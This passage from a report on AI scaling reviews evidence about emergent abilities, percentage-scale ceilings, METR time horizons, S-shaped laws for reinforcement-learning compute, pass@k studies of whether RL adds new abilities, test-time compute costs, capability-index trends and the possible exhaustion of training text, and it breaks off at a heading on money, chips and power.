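Later work supports neither side completely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring rules. Schaeffer and other colleagues showed in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language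 Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts of task performance as still much noisier than forecasts of loss. Smooth improvement underlies many of the jumps, but new jumps are still hard to predict.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of scoring rule, because no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A small gain in a benchmark score may reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. Lewis accepts that scores can usually rank models correctly, but doubts that they can measure how much better one model is than another.

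### Predicting scores from compute

A developer with a fixed budget wants to know what score it can reach. Zhang and colleagues studied about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves, on six benchmarks. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after post-training. This score is close to the best that developers achieved with that much compute, but it doesn't depend too heavily on any single lucky or odd model.

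An S-curve in the logarithm of compute described these boundaries well. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated attainable score was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The researchers fitted curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%, but on MATH Level 5, newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

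For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5, which suggests that post-training supplied much of the gain in mathematics. An S-curve fitted early on would have shown a ceiling for small models that reflected the training methods of the time.

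Scores cannot exceed 100%, and both of the smooth formulas that Zhang and colleagues compared level off by design, so the flattening of these curves is weak evidence for any other kind of ceiling.

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar curve. Shukla fits an S-curve for MMLU-Pro scores to two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. The curve reaches 90% at 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95%. Shukla treats 90% as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason and learn as broadly as people do. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10^25 FLOP, about 3 at 10^26, and less than 1 beyond 10^27. Shukla puts the returns at the top at 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase and concludes that scale alone no longer leads to AGI.

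The calculation has several weaknesses. Two models are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and better data and algorithms may explain part of the difference between them. Shukla takes the exponent 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues and applies it to compute, but in their law it describes the effect of adding parameters. If a developer splits extra compute equally between parameters and data, the exponent for compute is 0.17. The figures also conflict with each other. If the rate of gain starts at 12 points per tenfold increase and falls by a factor of 3.6 with each further tenfold increase, accuracy would rise by about nine points in total, but only five points separate 90% from the asymptote.

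An invented model gives a good idea of how much of the slowdown comes merely from using a score that stops at 100%. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute always multiplies the model's odds of answering a question correctly by 3.8. Its capability, as measured by the ECI formula, then rises by the same amount each time. The model starts at 90%, where its score is rising at Shukla's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute.

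| Training compute (FLOP) | Score of the invented model | Its rate of gain (points per tenfold) | Shukla's rate of gain | Questions it answers correctly in a row, half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 90.0% | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 10^26 | 97.2% | 3.7 | 3 | 24 |
| 10^27 | 99.2% | 1.0 | about 1 | 90 |
| 10^28 | 99.8% | 0.3 | under 1 | 341 |

The invented model has no ceiling, yet its score gains slow almost exactly as they do on Shukla's curve. Nearly all of the "wall" therefore comes from the percentage scale. Real models may still be slowing down for other reasons, but we couldn't tell from a curve like this. The last column shows that each tenfold increase multiplies the number of questions the model can answer in a row by almost four, a gain that is hard to see in the percentage scores.

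### METR's time horizons

Task length has no maximum, so measuring it avoids this problem in principle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has used this measure to compare models since 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how long the work takes a person, although the model itself may need only minutes.

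| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The values for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Some of these values are a little high, because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6.

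A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that its horizon on the original set was 2 hours 17 minutes. On the new set, the same model's horizon was more than 50% longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls values above 16 hours unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails as well as enough that it completes. The tasks were too short for Mythos Preview, so its entry in the table is only a lower bound.

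METR released a longer and more varied set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in their full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a week of work. The length of task that the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

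Models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliable performance. On the original tasks, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The larger gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so GPT-5 failed some short tasks and completed some much longer ones. Extending a curve of METR's type through these two points would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, though an extrapolation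 that long gives only a rough estimate.

The success rate a user needs depends on the consequences of a failure. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published on the AI critic Gary Marcus's blog, contrasts two users of the same system. A researcher who checks every result can discard the failures, so a 50% success rate is very useful. A company that sends the output straight to its customers may need 95% to 99.9%.

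Statisticians have also questioned the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the early rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes was within this easier range, so later gains may represent more progress than early gains of the same size on METR's chart.

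The human times are also uncertain, because METR averages the times of people who succeeded and uses estimates for tasks that no tester completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, a bias that remains untested.

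### Long tasks in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed at research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, their success rate doubled from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose by a factor of 2.7, from 13% to 35%, on tasks of four to eight hours. The older agents fell furthest behind on the longest tasks, as we would expect if gains in accuracy compound over the steps of a task.

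However, length alone explains much less of the failure than the simple formula implies. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of one length. If errors were independent and equally likely throughout, they would have completed about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. The kind of work made a larger difference. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. When METR introduced the time horizon, it suggested that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. In OpenAI's data, lacking a particular skill seems to matter at least as much.

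These success rates are also far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and the ECI give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

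Part of this gap arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Even if specialists were ten times faster, the benchmark estimate for OpenAI would still be about three times too long. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, which a benchmark with automatic scoring tends to leave out.

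## Do reasoning training and longer thinking have ceilings of their own?

The Chinchilla law covers only pre-training. Reasoning models also depend on RL compute and test-time compute. Either of these could stop helping while more pre-training still improves the model, so researchers have to measure each one separately.

### The S-shaped law for RL

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a large RL run from a small one, as scaling laws had made possible for pre-training. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters repeatedly on a fixed set of about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, and its score was the share of correct attempts. They compared design choices in runs of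 about 4,000 GPU-hours, retested them in combination at 16,000, and used their final recipe in runs of up to 100,000.

After the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, the scores followed an S-curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

C is the RL compute spent so far and R(C) is the score at that point. R0 is the score before RL and A is the asymptote, so A − R0 is the most this training can add. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. B sets how steep the curve is around the midpoint. With B = 1, the model has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of Cmid and 91% at ten times Cmid. With B = 2, the figures are 1% and 99%.

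Suppose an invented recipe has R0 = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours. Its score is 0.30 + 0.30/2 = 0.45 at 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.30 + 0.30/1.1, or about 0.57, at 100,000, and 0.60 after rounding at a million. The table compares it with a second recipe that has an earlier midpoint, 3,000 GPU-hours, but a lower asymptote, 0.55.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Slow recipe (A = 0.60) | Fast recipe (A = 0.55) |
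|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The fast recipe leads until about 32,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared the two recipes at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run. Khatri and colleagues saw the same trade-off in practice. When they used more attempts for each update of the weights, the model needed over four times as much compute to reach half of its total gain, but the ceiling, A, rose from 0.610 to 0.645. Letting the model write longer answers had almost the same effect.

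Returns also diminish much faster here than in pre-training. Under the Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. For the slow recipe, going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours closes 82% of the remaining gap to A, and the next tenfold increase closes 89% of the rest. An RL run can therefore get so close to its asymptote that more compute adds almost nothing. By the fitted curve, Khatri's longest run had made about 98% of its possible gain when it ended.

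That long run also shows how much the estimate of A depends on the chosen formula. A power law fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours, it gave 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65. Three repeats of a shorter run gave values of A within about 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

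### What the asymptote belongs to

The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so A depends on both of those as well as the recipe. The numerical precision fix described earlier, a change to the recipe, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Yet when Khatri and colleagues removed that fix from their final recipe, A hardly changed on the 8-billion-parameter model, apparently because the other improvements had made training less sensitive to numerical errors.

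The asymptote also depends on the model. With the final recipe, the larger Llama 4 Scout had an asymptote of 0.710, and it passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Both models are transformers, so neither 0.52 nor 0.645 can be a limit of the architecture.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how pre-training affects what RL can achieve. They used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

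The lower a model's pre-training loss, the better it did after RL. At the largest amount of RL compute, ranking the models by loss or by puzzle score gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Most of the runs were too short to show a plateau, so Shen and colleagues described them with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Only the 20-million-parameter model had runs long enough to estimate the asymptote, A, and a lower pre-training loss also predicted a higher A. Because these runs used the same architecture and model size, better pre-training had raised the RL ceiling. One tiny chess model is weak evidence about large language models, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text. Pre-training loss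 again predicted the score at a given amount of RL compute, but they did not estimate a ceiling for this model.

The best way to divide compute between pre-training and RL depended on the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. RL wasted compute unless the model was already well pre-trained.

A is therefore unknown for most published runs. Cheng and colleagues say the plateau usually lies far beyond what researchers with limited compute can reach, but they don't survey other runs to establish this. They also prove that, in a simplified model of RL, a logarithm and an S-curve both closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range. This would explain why the two curves were so hard to tell apart early in their own runs.

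### Does RL add abilities or only reliability?

If RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, then pre-training sets the ceiling and RL brings the model closer to it. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k attempts.

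Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. Before RL, a model solves easy problems on 40% of attempts and hard ones on 2%. After RL, it solves easy problems on 80% of attempts but hard ones on 0.1%, because it has nearly stopped using the unusual approaches that the hard ones need.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k before RL | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 40% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
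| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 56% |

RL has nearly doubled the score on a single attempt, yet with 128 attempts the original model solves far more problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They compared open models before and after RL. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when given few attempts, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it when given 128 attempts. The originals could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained versions could.

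A model that makes many attempts at a mathematics problem can also guess the answer by luck, so the researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had correct reasoning. The researchers saw the same crossover in coding, where lucky guesses are unlikely because a program must pass a set of tests.

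Later experiments have found similar effects. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before a short RL run and right afterwards. Before the run, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In a test of factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL made facts much easier to retrieve, but the advantage over the original model shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that RL "sharpens" a model without expanding it, because in a run with Qwen3-14B the score on one attempt rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall is weak evidence for a loss of ability, since it would match solving 19 problems out of 30 instead of 20.

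The way RL works helps explain these results. In the usual method, training reinforces whichever of a model's attempts at a problem score above their average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. RL can therefore reinforce a rare solution only after the model has happened to find it. A solution that the model finds on 1% of attempts has about a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16, while one that it finds on 0.01% of attempts has about a 0.16% chance.

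This suggests two ways to exceed the original model's abilities, and researchers have tried both. One is to train for longer. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on mixed reasoning tasks and reported new solution strategies. The other is to help the model find its first successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model a little guidance from a teacher on problems it could not quite solve. Ordinary RL could then reinforce the solutions, and pass@256 improved more consistently than without the guidance.

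Total scores can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that the trained model solved some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The total did not rise, because the trained model failed an even larger number that the original had solved. Some of the apparent gains may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time, and might succeed in the next 256 without any training.

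Cheng and colleagues found that after RL, their Qwen model usually did better on one attempt but worse on 1,024 attempts (pass@1024), especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the model rarely solved before, RL raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% on 1,024. The training data also mattered, as adding some coding problems to the mathematics reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark.

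They also classified the strategies the model used on 240 questions. After RL, it used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that these strategies were new, since a strategy the original model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in them. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies is enough to raise or lower pass@k, so a higher pass@1024 doesn't require a new strategy.

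*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL on a much larger model, with a trillion parameters. The model's pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while its single-attempt score kept climbing. RL seems to have widened the range of problems the model could solve early in training, and then mostly made it more reliable.

Chess shows this process most clearly, because Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The two effects partly cancelled out, and pass@16 hardly changed for the larger models.

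Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds on 36% of attempts. The model could already produce the solution in principle, but too rarely for anyone to use, so for practical purposes it has gained an ability. Yue and colleagues accept that random tokens would also produce a correct solution eventually, which is why they limit k, the number of attempts per problem, to values that are feasible to run.

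Their own results also show that a model's pass@k before RL is not a limit on what the network can learn. They tested distillation, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters beat its original version at every number of attempts they tried, so the network could learn abilities that ordinary RL had not produced.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models and from tasks with short, checkable answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that RL has allowed frontier models to complete tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of test-time compute had let them do before, but it gives no pass@k results for those tasks. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with more RL would overtake the original, and suggest training on tasks with many rounds of interaction. The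 experiments are much stronger evidence for a ceiling on short RL runs than for one on RL in general.

### Thinking for longer

Test-time compute has its own diminishing returns. A typical example is the chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Ord estimates from it in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that 100 times more thinking raised the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. The score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points and each doubling about 9.

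An example shows how such a line can arise. Suppose a benchmark has five equally large groups of problems. A model solves problems in the first group on every attempt, those in the second on one attempt in 10, and those in the other three on one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. A program checks the answers and keeps any correct one. With 10 attempts per problem the model solves 35% of the benchmark, with 100 it solves 55%, and with 1,000 it solves 75%. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 percentage points, equivalent to one more group. Longer reasoning may work partly in the same way, since a model can try several approaches and check them within a single answer.

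The cost rises much faster than the score. If a question costs one unit at the bottom of Ord's range, it costs 100 at the top, and the cost per correct answer rises from 5 units (one success in five) to 125 (four in five). That may be worth paying for a single valuable problem, but a company that answers millions of questions has to pay the higher price on every one.

Another limitation of making many attempts is that the gain in pass@k is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct answer. In coding, tests may do this. Elsewhere, a developer can take the model's most common answer, but this fails when the model usually makes the same mistake.

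Ord notes that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80%, and that others have a flatter slope. In the invented benchmark, a group of problems that the model never solves would produce such a ceiling. More attempts would not raise it, but a better model would. Written reasoning also changes which problems a transformer can compute, but these curves measure a different limit.

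### Ord's case that RL is running out

Ord mainly argues that RL scales much worse than thinking for longer. On OpenAI's o1 chart, 100 times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from 100 times more thinking. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A later chart for o3 looked similar: the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

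These gains still required little extra compute overall, because RL started from such a small share of training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, though, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord read a chart from xAI as showing that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025, and thought other leading companies were probably close.

Ord estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match the jump between successive GPT generations, which took roughly 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates suggest that matching such a jump with longer thinking takes about 1,000 times more thinking. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, so it would need about a million times more compute. Ord concludes that this is out of reach and that developers will have to rely on longer thinking, which they pay for with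 every use. Most of the improvement in early reasoning models came from longer reasoning, which in one example was about 30 times longer. On this view, RL mainly taught models to use the extra time well.

Epoch AI agrees that RL improves performance largely through longer outputs but considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 chart, and Ord had few data points for estimating the slopes. Better recipes can also change the slope. Epoch AI points out that Khatri's best recipe improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as a common older method, although in much smaller runs than OpenAI's. If OpenAI achieved a similar improvement, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold and the millionfold one to 1,000-fold. At the current fivefold annual growth in training compute, a 1,000-fold increase would take a little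 over four years.

The S-curve complicates both positions. Ord extends a straight line, but if a recipe has an asymptote, more RL compute eventually adds almost nothing, so the line is too optimistic for one fixed recipe, model and set of problems. Developers change all three, however, and experiments by Khatri's and Shen's teams show that better recipes and better pre-training can improve the results. Ord also assumed that pre-training had stalled, but the losses OpenAI has since published fell steeply in 2026, which gives RL a stronger model to start from.

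Epoch AI also replies that the cost of using models is falling. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At that rate, in two to three years, a result that needs 100 times more thinking would cost what the shorter answer costs today.

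Although answers get cheaper, each new level of performance at the frontier starts out expensive. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord suggests that the cost of running AI agents may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks they can finish. Ord also describes every kind of compute scaling, not only RL, as inefficient, with steady gains that depend on exponentially growing inputs and so cannot continue forever. This argument concerns resources, so it would hold even if neither RL nor longer thinking had an asymptote.

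## Has measured progress slowed, and what could slow it?

Public scores showed no slowdown up to September 2026. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the models that set records on the ECI. The line for non-reasoning models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models starts with OpenAI's first in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year.

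| Model | Release | ECI | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Non-reasoning |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Non-reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | Non-reasoning |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | Reasoning |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Reasoning |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Reasoning |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Reasoning |
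| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | Reasoning |

The reasoning models have improved at a steady rate. The record rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Both are just under 15 points a year.

No model released between then and mid-August beat Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, scored 167, slightly above the 165 that the trend line projected. A pause of two or three months is weak evidence of a plateau, because the 90% interval around most of the top scores extends about three points either way, and the frontier takes roughly eleven weeks to gain that much. The trend line projects a score of about 169 for early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175.

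The size of an ECI point is easier to judge from single benchmarks. At 14 points a year, a developer whose best model scores 50% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI would have one that scores about 95% a year later. On WeirdML, where scores rise more slowly with capability, the increase would be from 50% to about 75%. At the older rate of 6 points a year, scores would rise from 50% to about 78% on ARC-AGI and 62% on WeirdML.

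### One method slowed and another took over

In early 2025, extending the trend line for non-reasoning models to September 2026 would have given a score of about 145, some 22 points below Astra's. That projection would have missed developers' switch to reasoning models.

Two pairs of models show how much reasoning training initially raised scores. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, less than four weeks later. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1, a gain of 6.6 points that would have taken about a year at the non-reasoning trend. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model, and the one that reasons before answering scored 5.7 points higher.

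A one-off jump like this explains why the second line starts higher, but not why it is steeper. Cheap early increases in RL compute may explain part of the steepness. If they explained all of it, progress should have slowed once RL took up a large share of training compute. Ord believed RL's share was large at the leading companies by mid-2025, but the record has risen just as fast since then.

The two slopes don't separate the contributions of pre-training and RL, though. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the first line ends there by definition. OpenAI's published losses suggest that later reasoning models also started from better pre-trained models.

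The date of the change is uncertain too. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used data up to December 2025 and found that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. April 2024 was five months before the first reasoning models, so either something else contributed or there were too few models to date the change precisely.

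More frequent releases could also have made progress look faster than it was. Epoch AI's April 2026 report therefore defined the frontier in four ways. One draws a straight line between successive records, so that more frequent releases make no difference. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each version, beginning with a constant rate of progress, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

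### Steady gains from multiplying inputs

Steady yearly gains are compatible with diminishing returns because developers have multiplied their inputs every year. Training compute currently grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years (1/log₁₀ 5). A developer can therefore get the same improvement every year even though each unit of compute adds far less than it did the year before.

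Better algorithms shorten the wait. Growth in effective compute is the fivefold growth in compute multiplied by the yearly gain from algorithms, which is roughly two- to sixfold, as mentioned at the start.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time per tenfold increase | ECI points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 1.4 years | 20 |
| 2× | 10× | 1 year | 14 |
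| 3× | 15× | 10 months | 12 |
| 6× | 30× | 8 months | 9 |

The last column assumes the current rate of 14 points a year. The same record of progress could mean 14 points per tenfold increase in effective compute or 9, and nobody outside the companies can say which is closer. Measured in tenfold steps, algorithms would account for 30% of the growth in effective compute at the low end of the range and just over half at the high end.

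Narrowing the range would require compute figures for many models, since researchers estimate efficiency by comparing the compute older and newer models needed for the same performance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The developers of 2026's closed frontier models have not published the models' training compute either.

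Epoch AI can often estimate a model's compute from its hardware or architecture. When it can't, it may infer the compute from benchmark scores. Estimates made this way can't be used to measure how much compute improves performance, because they rely on an assumed relationship between the two.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how slower spending would affect progress, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and ECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year, progress would drop from 14 points a year to about 9. If compute stopped growing, progress would drop to about 6 points a year, or anywhere from 4 to 7 across the range of efficiency estimates. The slowdown may be even larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

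### Will the text run out?

Under the Chinchilla rule, if compute grows fivefold each year, training tokens grow 2.2-fold each year. Leading models already train on tens of trillions of tokens. Stanford HAI cites Epoch AI projections that, under certain assumptions, developers will exhaust the stock of human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

That window is fairly narrow, considering how hard it is to count the world's usable text, because training datasets grow exponentially. If a developer uses 30 trillion tokens today and 300 trillion exist, the supply lasts just under three years. Ten times as much text would add just under three more.

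A shortage of text would matter because, in the Chinchilla law, extra parameters can't make up for missing data. If a developer has reached 100 times Chinchilla's compute with 14 trillion tokens and can't get more text, the published constants imply that the next tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by 0.021 instead of 0.036. No number of parameters would bring the loss below 1.776, which a developer with unlimited text could reach at roughly 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute. This ceiling would apply only to adding parameters to a fixed body of text.

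Developers can train on the same text more than once, though a model learns less from a repeated passage than from a new one. They can also train on text written by models, but the evidence on this synthetic data is mixed. Stanford HAI describes research in which models got worse when synthetic text replaced real text, and later work in which keeping some real text prevented this. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster at scale, but the resulting models were no better than those trained on real text. Training on synthetic text alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks. Stanford HAI concludes that there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training.

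It is more useful after pre-training. RL is limited more by the supply of tasks with checkable answers than by human text, so the move to reasoning models has made text less of a constraint. However, Shen's chess experiments suggest that RL still works better on a well pre-trained model.

Developers can also get better results from existing text by selecting it carefully. Stanford HAI's main example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model whose developers removed duplicates and low-quality text. It has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, which reportedly has 3 trillion, and Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks. However, Stanford HAI's chart shows Olmo scoring 78.1% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many problems wrong. RL also strongly affects mathematics scores, so better data can't fully explain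 Olmo's results.

New web pages will ease the shortage of training text less than they would if people wrote all of them. The research firm Graphite estimates that AI systems have written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Some companies have turned to private sources. Amazon, for example, licensed the content of the New York Times for training in May 2025. The shortage has not yet visibly stopped progress in pre-training, since OpenAI's pre-training losses fell steeply in 2026, but OpenAI has not published how much text it used or where it came from.

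### Money, chips and power

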